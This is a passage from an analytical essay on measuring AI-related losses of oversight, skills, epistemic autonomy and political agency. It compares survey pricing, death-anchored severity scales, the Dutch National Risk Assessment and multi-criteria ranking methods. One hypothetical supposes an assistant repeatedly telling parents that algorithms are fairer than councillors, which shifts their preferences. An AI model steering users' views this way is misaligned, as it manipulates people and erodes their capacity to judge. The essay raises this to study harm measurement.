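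To price a skill in the same way, economists would need jobs that differ in how much they erode it, and workers who know the odds of losing it. A radiologist might demand an extra $3,000 a year to work at a hospital where she has a 5% chance of losing her ability to read scans unaided. That would value the skill at $60,000. But nobody knows the real odds, and the $60,000 only covers what the skill is worth to her, not what her patients would lose if the AI failed.

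The method also depends on people taking small risks seriously. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the risk of a fatal crash from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. People still prefer to drive at the limit because they treat both risks as zero. Similarly, workers who think they could never gradually lose a skill would ask for no extra pay, so the method would price the skill at zero.

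Researchers cannot use wages to value a lost vote, because no employer pays workers more to accept a risk of losing their vote.

### Asking people what they would give up

When there is no market for something, economists can use a **stated-preference survey** to ask people how much they would pay to keep it, or how much they would have to receive to give it up. The two amounts can differ a lot, partly because people can't pay more than they have but can demand any sum as compensation.

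Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, used such a survey to price free elections. In spring 2025 they showed people in eight countries pairs of imaginary societies and asked them to choose between the two. The societies varied at random in seven ways, including the respondent's own income, how often people were afraid to walk alone at night, and whether free elections decided who governed. Nobody had to name a price, because the researchers could work it out from the choices:

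price of elections = effect of elections on the chance of choosing a society ÷ effect of one extra average income

For example, suppose people are 24 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it has elections, and 20 points more likely if it offers them an extra income equal to the national average. The price of elections is then 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 average incomes. People would need that much extra every month to accept a society without elections.

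The median price was 119% of average monthly income in the United States, or about $7,100 a month. It was 170% in Argentina, 46% in urban India and 27% in urban China.

These prices are sensitive to how researchers design the survey. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) reports an American price of 219% from an earlier survey. Americans may have come to care less about elections since then, but the later survey also offered a wider range of incomes and added safety as something to choose, and either change could have affected the price.

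Neither survey put a monetary value on the kind of loss that AI might cause. The city in our example still holds free elections, but a new council can't change how the city allocates school places. A survey could offer respondents choices between two cities that differ in local taxes, school quality, and whether a new council could change the allocation within a year. Respondents would have to understand what this last difference means in practice, and most people have probably never thought about it.

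A survey about skills looks more feasible. Patients could choose between hospitals that differ in cost, waiting time and how many diagnoses the doctors would miss during an AI outage. This would price the doctors' skills by their value to patients, which the radiologist's wages don't measure.

### A severity scale anchored on deaths

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) rates harms on a common scale instead of pricing each one. It adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. Each of the scale's six severity levels starts at a certain number of deaths, and the researchers matched other kinds of harm to that number. The table shows four of their seven kinds of impact, with the lowest figure for each level.

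| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Riots and violence in several cities |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Widespread rioting, or martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Several states severely destabilised |
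| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Order and government break down in dozens of countries |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | "Widespread civilizational collapse" |

(Two of the entries look like misprints. Damage at level 4 would be $400 billion if it followed the pattern of the first three levels, and the 15,000 people out of work at level 5 are fewer than at level 3.)

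The death figures are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The ratio between one level and the next therefore grows as the scale rises. It takes 35 harms at the bottom of level 2 to match one at the bottom of level 3, so the level numbers of two harms can't be added to get their combined severity.

A scale like this implicitly puts prices on harms, though it looks like an alternative to doing so. Level 1 equates one death with $10 million of damage and with 300 people out of work for at least a year, so each person's time out of work counts as about $33,000 of damage. Anyone who thinks a year without work is worse than that has reason to disagree with the scale.

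To rate a harm, an assessor estimates the size of each relevant kind of impact and then picks a severity level or a range of levels. For something intangible, such as an erosion of trust, the assessor can rely on structured expert judgement.

An assessor rating the city's loss of political agency would find that it doesn't reach level 1 in any of the four columns. Nobody has died. Rebuilding the school places office might cost $2 million, and level 1 starts at $10 million. Perhaps 40 people lost their jobs, and level 1 starts at 300. Social disruption looks like the most relevant column, but parents may not be protesting at all. If 100 cities did the same, the total cost would be $200 million and the harm would reach level 2, but only because of the cost of rebuilding 100 offices.

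Unrest is a poor measure of lost political agency, because people who protest usually still hope to influence something, and a population that has given up may be very quiet. Wisakanto and colleagues also list Brexit, alongside the Iraq War, as an example of a level 4 harm. Whatever harm Brexit did, it followed a referendum, so voters were using their political agency rather than losing it.

The framework rates some closer examples directly. It puts "over-dependency on the system in a group of notable size" at level 2, alongside a plane crash, and the disempowerment of humanity at level 6. But Wisakanto and colleagues don't define a notable size. At $200 million, the loss is $20,000 per person in a group of 10,000 and $200 per person in a group of a million.

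The choice of deaths as the anchor also matters. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that people might accept very different amounts of risk if the measure were quality of life instead of lives lost. They find the framework promising but are not yet confident enough to recommend any single framework on its own, and they see no consensus on how to rate the severity of AI harms.

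### Whether an exchange rate exists

Some philosophers doubt that a correct price exists. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be **incommensurable**, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

A panel can test whether two harms are equally bad by making one of them slightly worse. Suppose it can't decide whether it would be worse for a hospital to lose its doctors' unaided skills or to lose $5 million. If those losses were equally bad, losing $5.1 million would be worse than losing the skills. So if the panel still can't decide at $5.1 million, the original two losses were not equally bad.

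Raz also thought that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum doesn't really have a friend, and some citizens may see their vote the same way. When such people refuse to put a price on their vote in a survey, their refusal reflects how they value it rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

I think the usual reply, that the hospital has to choose anyway and its choice reveals a price, proves less than it seems to.

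 A hospital that picks the money may simply have picked, and might choose differently next year without having made a mistake either time.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. It may be impossible to rank Mozart against Michelangelo for creativity, but Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so composers and sculptors can be compared. Similarly, losing the doctors' skills is clearly worse than losing $100 and clearly less bad than losing the whole hospital. A panel could narrow this down to a range, perhaps $1 million to $50 million, within which no single figure is correct. That range is far too wide for a capital ratio, but the supervisor could use it to reject a plan that gives up the skills to save $200,000.

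### Prices that fall as the loss grows

People who have lost an ability may stop valuing it. Beckers and colleagues show how this can reduce a calculated harm to zero. They measure harm against a default, the level of wellbeing that someone can reasonably expect. In their example, a drug keeps a patient stable but doesn't cure them, and their condition scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). An operation would probably cure the patient but might be fatal. If the default is full health, staying on the drug is a harm of 0.5. Once the patient has got used to the drug, 0.5 becomes a reasonable default and the harm drops to zero, although the patient is no healthier.

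The surveys contain hints of adaptation. Adserà and colleagues found in 2026 that people who were often afraid to walk alone at night placed less value on extra safety than people who usually felt safe. Adaptation would also explain why people in China put a low price on elections, but urban Indians have elections and put a low price on them too. The researchers say their study can't show where these values come from.

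A supervisor can avoid some of the problem by fixing the default in advance, or by surveying people who still have the ability. But people aren't always wrong to stop valuing an ability they've lost, as with drivers who no longer care about navigating by the stars, so the supervisor needs some reason besides the survey to count the loss as a harm.

AI could also influence the preferences that the survey measures. Suppose parents ask an assistant about school places for several years, and it keeps telling them that algorithms are fairer than councillors. They might then accept less money to give up their say, so the measured harm would shrink as the AI's influence grew.

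The election surveys offer no direct evidence of this, but they do show that people who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy put a lower price on free elections, even compared with others in the same country. An AI system that spread this belief could plausibly lower the price, although the correlation doesn't prove that it would.

Families, teachers and newspapers also shape preferences, and researchers still use surveys. The parents may also have good evidence that the algorithm is fairer. A supervisor could compare heavy AI users with similar people who use it less, or let respondents discuss the question together before answering. These methods help least with epistemic autonomy, because people who can no longer examine their own beliefs would need that ability to judge how much it mattered.

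### Whose money and whose vote

Prices also depend on income. In the 2023 survey by Adserà and colleagues, the average Brazilian would have accepted about $2,100 a month to give up free elections, while the average American wanted about $13,200 (both adjusted for the cost of living). Adding up these dollar amounts would make one American's loss count for as much as six Brazilians'. As a share of average income, the amounts are much closer, at 168% in Brazil and 219% in the United States.

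The later survey helps explain the gap. Elections had about the same effect on people's choices whether the imaginary society offered them a high or a low income. But an extra dollar matters less to someone with a high income, so it took more dollars to make up for losing elections. To handle this, a supervisor can use one price for everyone or measure losses as a share of income. Either is defensible, but the choice depends on a judgment about whose losses should count for how much, which can't be derived from the survey.

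Something that no individual can sell is harder to price. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 voters, a voter might sell their vote for $50 because one vote rarely decides an election, and a buyer could get control of the city for $5 million. But if each voter wanted $7,100 a month to live without elections, the total would be $710 million a month. A supervisor should use the second total because it measures the value of having elections at all, while the first adds up the prices of single votes, each sold as if everyone else kept theirs.

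No one can buy clean air or political agency just for themselves, but economists still value clean air by adding up what each person would pay for it. Political agency is harder to value this way because a city would also use it to decide whether to accept money for giving it up. If most residents accepted, they would be selling the votes of those who refused and of children too young to be asked.

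### Adding up harm across people

Even with a price for each person's loss, it isn't obvious that a supervisor should add the prices together. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle about headaches from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think that one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if each headache counts for anything, enough of them will outweigh the death. Similarly, a simple sum could treat five million drivers losing the ability to read a map as a bigger loss than a hospital's surgeons losing the ability to operate without AI.

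It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose an AI system deprives 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents of their say over school places, and each loss counts as 1 unit. The total is 1,000 whether those residents are scattered across the city or all live in one poor neighbourhood. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty for the second case. The supervisor would list in advance the groups that need protection, and add a fixed amount if the average harm in any of them exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin.

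If the 1,000 people all live in a neighbourhood of 2,000, the average harm there is 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the whole city. With a margin of 0.1 and a penalty of 500, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The formula doesn't supply the margin or the penalty, so the supervisor has to defend both. If the penalty is very large, the supervisor will prefer any option that spares the listed groups, however much harm it does to everyone else.

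People's answers can also depend on how familiar the risk is. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of dying, we would expect five deaths. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people are hardly bothered by this risk when it comes from driving to buy headache pills, but are alarmed when it comes from a poisonous gas. People surveyed about AI could therefore put a high price on avoiding a dramatic takeover and a low one on avoiding harm from an existing habit, such as letting an assistant check their facts, even if the losses were the same size.

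### The parts that have a price

Some consequences of the four harms can be converted to money. If 40 doctors each need 10 days of retraining at $1,500 a day, the hospital pays $600,000. If they miss more cancers during an AI outage, the supervisor can estimate the extra deaths and apply the value of a statistical life. Suppose weaker oversight means that a clerk who used to catch half of an AI system's errors now catches a fifth. If the system gets 100 of every 1,000 insurance claims wrong, another 30 errors get through, and at $2,000 each they cost $60,000.

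| Loss | What a supervisor can price | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Errors that get through, extra reviewers | The ability to step in when something unforeseen goes wrong |
| Skills | Retraining, slower service, harm to patients or customers during an outage | Skills that nobody is left to teach |
| Epistemic autonomy | Money lost by acting on false beliefs, independent fact-checking | The ability to check a belief that happens to be true |
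| Political agency | Rehiring staff, running a second process alongside the AI | The ability of voters to change a decision |

Some of these costs overlap. Retraining might restore both skill and oversight, for example, and the supervisor should count it only once.

The cost of repairing a loss can settle a decision even though it doesn't measure the value of what people lost. The city saves $500,000 a year, or $5 for each of its 100,000 residents, by not keeping the staff who could take over school placement from the AI. The council can decide whether being able to change the system is worth at least $5 a year per resident without knowing what political agency is worth. The comparison no longer gives an easy answer when the repair would cost thousands of dollars per person, or when no amount of money would bring the ability back.

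## Scoring on several criteria and combining the scores

A supervisor who can't put a price on each loss can use multi-criteria scoring, which means rating the losses separately and then combining or comparing the ratings. The Netherlands has used this method since 2007 to compare disasters such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The Dutch National Risk Assessment is a useful precedent because experts rate damage to democracy on the same five-step scale as deaths and costs.

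The method is still in use. The Dutch cabinet's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the national security strategy for 2023–2029 and the risk analysis it is based on remain the government's framework.

### Rating damage to democracy

The method's developers describe it most fully in a handbook, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues, 2012). Experts read a scenario and rate its impact on ten criteria, including deaths, costs, disruption of everyday life and "violation of the democratic system". They label the impact on each criterion from A (very low) to E (catastrophic), or give no label if the criterion doesn't apply.

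For some criteria, the labels stand for numbers. The table shows two examples from ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). (ANV is the network of research institutes and intelligence services that carries out the assessment.)

| Label | Deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Limited | Fewer than 10 | Less than €50 million |
| B. Substantial | 10 to 100 | Up to €500 million |
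| C. Serious | 100 to 1,000 | Up to €5 billion |
| D. Very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to €50 billion |
| E. Catastrophic | More than 10,000 | More than €50 billion |

If equal labels mean equally bad outcomes, the table implies a price for each death, as the severity scale anchored on deaths did. Level C starts at 100 deaths or €500 million, so the price is €5 million per death. An expert who gives damage to democracy a C is also rating it at least as bad as 100 deaths, probably without thinking of it that way.

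Nobody can count damage to democracy this way, so van der Horst and colleagues break it into six indicators: harm to political representation, the work of government and its officials, public order, the independence of the courts, constitutional rights and freedoms, and core values such as tolerance and trust between citizens. The experts decide how many of these a scenario affects, how badly, and for how long, counting only structural damage on a national scale.

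The current rules, in ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), drop core values and keep the other five indicators. This table turns them into a label:

| Overall damage | 1 or 2 indicators affected | 3 or 4 affected | All 5 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Average | – | C | D |
| Substantial | C | D | E |

The damage is "substantial" overall if it is substantial for at least half of the affected indicators. In 2012 a single one was enough. The label also goes up by one step if the damage is limited but lasts more than half a year for every affected indicator. (If four indicators are affected and the damage to all of them is substantial, the label is E.)

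Suppose every Dutch city let an AI system allocate its school places and laid off the staff who used to do it, so that newly elected councils could no longer change the process. This plausibly affects two indicators, political representation and the work of government. If the experts consider the damage limited, the label is A, raised to B because the damage lasts. If they consider the damage to either indicator substantial, the label is C. ANV treats a rating of C or higher as disruption of society, so the result depends on whether the experts choose "limited" or "substantial".

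The Dutch scale's guidelines don't help much in scoring an honest council that voters still trust but that can't change anything, because it doesn't resemble any of their examples. Most of the examples are things somebody does to an institution, such as intimidation, bribery or disinformation, and the others concern a loss of public trust. Damage to political representation counts as substantial if, for instance, it affects a large share of politicians or people stop voting en masse. A supervisor who wanted to use the scale for AI would need to add an indicator for whether elected bodies can still reverse a decision.

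Experts must also show how unsure they are by giving a lower and an upper limit alongside the most likely label. The true label should almost certainly lie between these limits. For the cities, they might choose C as the most likely label, with limits of A and D.

### Losses that build up slowly

Most of the Dutch scenarios are incidents with a clear beginning, such as a power failure. Van der Horst and colleagues recognised that this neglects slow trends and added what they call "process scenarios". In these, people may fail to notice the trend, notice it but be unable to stop it, or put off acting because the remedy would hurt in the short term. Growing reliance on AI could fit any of these descriptions. For example, a company might put off keeping its staff in practice because it would have to pay them to do some work more slowly than the AI would.

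The handbook illustrates the steps with Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks. Diagnosed cases in the Netherlands rose from 6,500 in 1994 to 22,000 in 2009. The experts first describe the trend and what drives it. For each criterion, they then list the circumstances that could cause damage and choose a label for each version of them. Closing a local wood for a month would get an A for loss of territory, while closing woods across the country for a summer would get a C.

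Next, they check which circumstances depend on each other or can't occur together, and build up to three versions of the scenario. In the minimum version, cases grow by 2,000 a year until 2025 and then level off because doctors get better at diagnosing and fighting the disease. In the maximum version, cases grow exponentially, and the government reacts too late and then too drastically, which causes serious unrest. The third version is the course of events the experts consider most likely. They label each version and estimate its likelihood for periods up to 25 years ahead.

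This would suit AI quite well, because people's responses are part of the scenario. In a minimum version for the cities, some councils might keep a small team that can take over from the AI, and others might copy them after the first failure. In a maximum version, the last people who know the process might retire before anyone tries to change it.

ANV's 2022 assessment treats slow trends more cautiously. It describes these "latent threats" in words, without scoring their impact or likelihood. One example is a shortage of trained technical specialists, which could leave the country unable to keep its critical infrastructure resilient. AI might cause a similar loss of skills. ANV also notes that latent threats often have a tipping point after which they are very difficult to deal with, and that people may recognise that point only after it has passed.

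Under the current rules, a slow loss of skills would probably get a description but no label. A stress test can avoid this problem by describing an incident that happens after the slow loss. Experts would find it hard to rate "skills decline for ten years", but they can label the consequences of "the AI fails for six weeks after ten years of declining skills".

### From labels to a total

To compare scenarios, the Dutch combine the labels into a total. This takes two choices. The **weights** set how much each criterion counts, and the **value function** turns each label into a number:

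total = sum of (weight of criterion × value of its label)

In the 2012 method, all ten criteria have the same weight, and each label is worth three times the one before it. An A counts as 1, a B as 3, a C as 9, a D as 27 and an E as 81. A scenario with an E on every criterion scores 810.

The minimum version of the Lyme scenario has an E for chronic illness, a label between B and C for costs, and five As. Its total is 89 to 95 points: 81 for the E, 3 to 9 for costs, and 5 for the As. The E contributes about nine tenths of the total. If the labels were worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, the total would be 12 to 13, and the E would contribute about 40% of it.

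Adding up labels also allows compensation, in which good scores on some criteria offset a bad score on another. A scenario that gets an E for democracy and has no effect on the other criteria averages 8.1 points per criterion, slightly less than a C, so someone who saw only the average could mistake the end of Dutch democracy for a moderate harm.

ANV has since changed the structure, and the current guidelines have 18 criteria, which RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists under six national security interests. The 2022 assessment calculates each scenario's overall impact from its ratings on the six interests. But the guidelines have no chapter on weights or on adding up the scores, and the assessment's outline of its method doesn't include the formula. Without it, outsiders can dispute a label but can't recalculate the overall impact the way they could recalculate a bank's capital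 ratio.

An extreme label still seems to count for a lot, judging by one of the 2022 scenarios. In it, an attack on a cloud service provider does the maximum possible damage to the integrity of digital infrastructure and has hardly any other effects, yet its overall impact is rated "very serious", the second-highest rating. With the factor of three, a plain average over all 18 criteria would be about 4.5 points, between a B and a C.

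### Two scenarios that change places

The value function can determine which of two scenarios is rated worse. Suppose a supervisor rates AI scenarios on the four losses, with equal weights. In scenario S, people lose all ability to influence a decision but lose nothing else, so S gets an E for political agency and no other label. In scenario T, political agency is unharmed, but human oversight, skills and epistemic autonomy each get a C.

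| Value of the labels A to E | Scenario S | Scenario T | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 9 | T |
| Factor of three: 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 81 | 27 | S |
| Factor of ten: 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 | S |

In general, if each label is worth *b* times the one below, S scores *b*⁴ and T scores 3*b*², so S is worse whenever *b* is greater than √3, or about 1.73. A supervisor who thinks each label is twice as bad as the one below should rank S as worse, and one who thinks it's one and a half times as bad should rank T as worse.

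The labels aren't enough to determine which supervisor is right, because they form an ordinal scale and every row of the table is consistent with their order. To decide, someone has to ask the experts a different question, such as whether they would accept three Cs to prevent one E. Their answer would be a judgement about what matters, and another panel could reasonably disagree.

Each label for deaths starts at ten times as many deaths as the one below, so a factor of ten makes sense if every death counts the same. With the factor of three, ten times as many deaths only triple the score. The labels for political agency aren't based on a quantity, so we can't work out in the same way how many Cs an E is worth.

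The ranking also depends on the weights. With equal steps, S ties with T if political agency weighs 1.8 times as much as each of the other losses, since 5 × 1.8 = 9. With the factor of three, S remains worse unless political agency has less than a third of the weight of each of the other losses.

Grouping the criteria is a less obvious way to change their weights. Oversight, skills and epistemic autonomy could all belong to one interest, "human competence", and political agency could be another. If the two interests have equal weight and the supervisor averages the criteria within each, political agency gets more weight without anyone openly deciding this or changing a label. S then scores 2.5 with equal steps and T scores 1.5, and S is worse even with the value function that favoured T.

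The same thing happens in the Dutch assessment. Five of the 18 current criteria concern the international legal order and one concerns nature. Weighting the criteria equally would give these interests 28% and 6% of the total, while weighting the interests equally would give them 17% each.

Uncertainty about the labels can matter just as much. With the factor of three, S's total could range from 9 to 81 points if its E for political agency has a lower limit of C. T's total has the same range if each of its three Cs could really be a B or a D.

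### What the Dutch checks reveal

Van der Horst and colleagues recognize that their totals depend on such choices. In the standard procedure, analysts therefore recalculate the totals with the lower and upper limits, with equal weights for the interests instead of the criteria, and with both of the other value functions in the table above. A scenario is robust if it keeps its place in every recalculation. S and T would not, so the supervisor should report that their order is undecided.

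Analysts also try four alternative sets of weights. These "weighting profiles" were meant to represent the different values people hold in Dutch society. In *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, Willis, Potoglou and colleagues (2012) examined whether the profiles were valid and how to develop weights that would represent the Dutch population. Van der Horst and colleagues concede in the handbook that research could not confirm the profiles' validity, but they kept them to identify scenarios that would matter more to someone with different values.

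That is a reasonable use for them, but it leaves the equal weights with little support. Equal weights don't favour any criterion, so they look neutral, but they imply that an E for damage to nature is exactly as bad as an E for deaths, and few people would arrive at that view by themselves.

The psychologist Charles Vlek criticised the method more broadly in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013). He praised the method's thoroughness but found its evaluation of impacts rigid. He also criticised the lack of stakeholder involvement, the unclear rules for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the "forced comparison" of scenarios that have little in common. He warned that an assessment run by experts may pre-empt political judgements, and recommended external review.

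ANV's 2022 report partly answers the last point by leaving the choice of priorities to policymakers and presenting the results from several perspectives rather than as one ranking. But the labels still come from expert meetings. This is especially awkward for political agency, because a small group of experts would judge how serious it is for the public to lose its say in decisions. A supervisor could at least let citizens choose the weights and leave only the labels to experts.

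### The trouble with adding likelihood

The Dutch place every scenario on a grid of impact against likelihood. Many organisations use such **risk matrices**. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that these matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

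This can happen with the current Dutch categories. Suppose one disaster would kill 900 people and has a 4% chance of happening in the next five years, and another would kill 1,100 and has a 0.6% chance. Both chances fall in the "somewhat likely" category, which runs from 0.5% to 5%. The first disaster gets a C for deaths and the second gets a D, so the second looks worse. But the expected toll is 36 deaths (900 × 4%) for the first and fewer than 7 for the second.

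Risks in the same cell can also be very different. A 0.6% chance of 110 deaths falls in the same cell as the 4% chance of 900 deaths, although its expected death toll is about 55 times smaller.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, and that the matrices can then be less accurate than choosing at random. Van der Horst and colleagues describe this pattern when they explain how to choose a representative scenario from a range that runs from likely and mild to unlikely and severe.

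The Dutch have a partial defence, because they don't claim that the grid measures expected harm. Van der Horst and colleagues reject multiplying likelihood by impact because people may not weigh the two equally. Vlek calls the method's use of the multiplication "half-hearted". Readers may well multiply the two in their heads anyway. The 2012 diagram also has logarithmic axes, which make a catastrophe look only a little worse than a very serious event. Wijnmalen (2009), in *De Nationale Risico Beoordeling*, calls good communication about how to interpret the diagram a "must".

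A stress test avoids some of these problems because it takes the scenario as given. The Federal Reserve doesn't multiply a bank's losses by the chance of a recession, and a supervisor testing a hospital against a six-week AI outage doesn't need to know how likely the outage is. But broad impact categories still hide differences. If the number of patients harmed rises from 110 to 900, the category may not change, so the supervisor should report any underlying number next to it.

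### When one harm causes another

Adding up the labels assumes that each describes a separate loss. If a decline in skills also weakens oversight, the total counts the same loss twice.

Double counting can also change the ranking. Suppose the C for oversight in scenario T comes entirely from the loss of skills. Counting the two as one reduces T's total with equal steps from 9 to 6, which is still worse than the 5 for S. If the C for epistemic autonomy has the same cause, T's total falls to 3 and S becomes the worse scenario.

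Harms that share a cause can each be scored without double counting. In the Lyme example, missed diagnoses increase deaths, chronic illness and healthcare costs. These are different consequences, so all three belong in the total. In the Dutch method, experts map such dependencies to keep their labels consistent. For example, experts who assume poor diagnosis when they rate deaths must also assume it when they rate costs.

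The 2022 guidelines also draw boundaries between the criteria. If hackers break into a computer network, the break-in counts as damage to digital infrastructure, while any costs or unrest that follow count under other criteria. Restrictions on movement count as disruption of daily life rather than damage to democracy. These rules stop experts from rating the same effect twice, and an AI stress test could use similar ones. For example, "skills" might cover only work people have to do without the AI, and "oversight" only the errors they catch while using it.

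A supervisor can test whether two labels overlap by repairing one loss and checking whether the other shrinks. Suppose insurance clerks used to catch 16 of 20 planted errors and now catch 8. If retraining them to assess claims by hand brings them back to 16, most of the loss of oversight was a loss of skill. If they only get to 10, something else is wrong, such as a target that rewards speed, and oversight should have its own label.

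Adding can also make the combined harm look too small. A city whose officials have lost their skills can recover if voters are able to elect a council that hires new ones. If voters have lost their influence instead, competent officials may still run the city. When both losses occur together, neither group can repair the other's damage, so the combination is probably much worse than the sum of the two labels. Experts can account for this by rating the combination as its own scenario.

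The 25 Dutch safety regions face a similar problem with disasters. NIPV's new handbook for them, *Handleiding Regionale risico-inventarisatie en -analyse* (2026), supports analysing risks together, partly because they are becoming more complex and interconnected.

### Ranking without made-up numbers

Some comparisons don't need a value function. If one scenario is at least as bad as another on every criterion and worse on at least one, it's worse overall, whatever numbers the labels stand for. For example, a scenario with a D for political agency and a C for skills is worse than one with a C and a B. This assumes that the criteria are all worth counting and don't interact in some strange way. A supervisor should look for these cases first, because choosing different weights can't change the result. Several methods are designed to compare pairs like S and T, where each scenario is worse on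 some criterion, with as few assumptions as possible.

**Counting failures.** In 2011, the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a method for measuring poverty when people lack different things, such as schooling, clean water or electricity. The United Nations uses it for its global poverty index. The method sets one cutoff for when a person is deprived on a single criterion and another for how many deprivations make a person poor.

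To apply this to AI, a supervisor might test ten cities on the four losses, count a C or worse as a failure, and call a city seriously affected if it has at least two failures. Suppose three cities have no failures, three have one, two have two and two have three. Four of the ten are seriously affected, and they fail on 2.5 of the four criteria on average, which is 62.5%. The Alkire-Foster score multiplies the two shares:

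0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25

Relabelling the steps as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 doesn't change this score, because the score depends only on which side of the cutoff each label falls. The score also shows which losses contribute most to it, and this would help a government decide what to repair.

The disadvantage is that an E counts no more than a C. S has one failure and T has three, so T looks worse, and a city in scenario S wouldn't qualify as seriously affected. If the supervisor moves the first cutoff to D, S has one failure and T has none, so the ranking reverses. The ranking therefore depends on the cutoff, much as it did on the value function. But people can more easily debate in public whether a C is acceptable than whether an E is worth 5 points or 81.

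**Outranking.** In the 1960s, the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed a family of methods that compare options in pairs. One version would treat T as at least as bad as S if T is at least as bad on a large enough share of the criteria, with a veto if S is drastically worse on any of the others.

T is worse than S on three of the four losses, or 75%. If the required share is 70%, T meets the first condition. But S has an E for political agency where T has no damage, and a supervisor could reasonably treat that as a veto. S is worse than T on only one of the four losses, which falls short of 70%. With that veto, neither scenario outranks the other, and the method leaves them unranked.

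This is a good answer to Vlek's complaint about forced comparisons, but it is less convenient for a supervisor who has to decide which problem to fix first. Outranking can also produce cycles, as the committee's votes on three plans for school places did, and someone still has to choose the 70% figure and the veto.

**An index from ordered ratings.** *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of AI harm using severity ratings of real incidents. The data come from a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, in which people have recorded the harms that occurred. The severity levels only need to be in order. The researchers measure how each type of harm is distributed across the levels with a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Political and physical harms are the most concentrated, and the researchers conclude that these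 need the most urgent action.

They report that the ranking stays stable when they change the order of severity or add errors to the ratings. This is valuable because the ratings are unreliable. They note that curators of another incident database often disagree about how severe the same incident was.

However, an index can contain assumptions about the gaps between levels even when it appears to use only their order. Suppose a type of harm has ten incidents, of which two are minor, three moderate and five severe. A simple index averages the share that are at least moderate (80%) and the share that are severe (50%), which gives 65%. If we number the levels 1, 2 and 3, the average incident scores 2.3, which is also 65% of the way from 1 to 3. The index always gives the same result as scoring the levels in equal steps, so it would rank S and T in the same order as the first row of the table.

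*AI Harmonics* also depends on reported incidents. A clerk who gradually stops checking the AI's decisions may never appear in a database, so a low ranking for that harm wouldn't show that it is rare.

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's scale (how serious it would be), scope (how many people it would affect), reversibility and probability. They can use these variables without combining them into a single number.

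Reversibility is the most useful addition to the Dutch approach. The Dutch rating for democracy considers whether limited damage lasts more than half a year, but it gives seven months of damage and permanent damage the same label. Under HUDERIA, an assessor would separate a city that could rehire the staff who handle school places within a year from one where nobody remembers how to do the job. Scope would be the same if both cities had 100,000 residents, and the scenario would make probability irrelevant.

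### From a score to a repair

A total of 81 points or a label of E doesn't show how large a fix is needed, such as how many people a city must hire, whereas a bank's capital shortfall shows how much capital the bank must raise.

The Dutch handle this in a separate step after the scoring, called capability analysis. A working group goes through the scenario again and lists what the country would need to cope with it, such as people, knowledge, equipment or agreements. It then picks the most important gaps and plans who should fill them. The separate labels are more helpful here than the total because they show where the damage is.

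The total is mostly useful for choosing which scenarios deserve this extra work. Van der Horst and colleagues suggest several ways to choose, including by highest impact, highest likelihood or easiest improvements. A supervisor with time to analyse only one of S and T would choose S using the factor of three and T using equal steps. If retraining could repair most of T within a few months while S needed a change in the law, starting with T might make sense even for someone who thinks S is worse. S would still need its own plan, because retraining would not give voters back control over a decision they can't change.

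## Testing what people can still do without the AI

Expert labels record what a panel believes people have lost, but a supervisor can often measure losses of skill and oversight directly by switching off the AI for a while or planting errors in its output to see who notices. Researchers have run such tests on doctors, programmers, schoolchildren and pilots. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measured different things.

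### Retention and dependence

Suppose a hospital's radiologists could read 80 of 100 test scans correctly before the hospital bought an AI system. Three years later, they read 92 of 100 comparable scans correctly with the AI but only 64 without it. Two measures describe the change:

retention ratio = unaided performance after AI use ÷ unaided performance before it = 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80

dependence gap = (aided performance − unaided performance) ÷ aided performance = (92 − 64) ÷ 92 ≈ 30%

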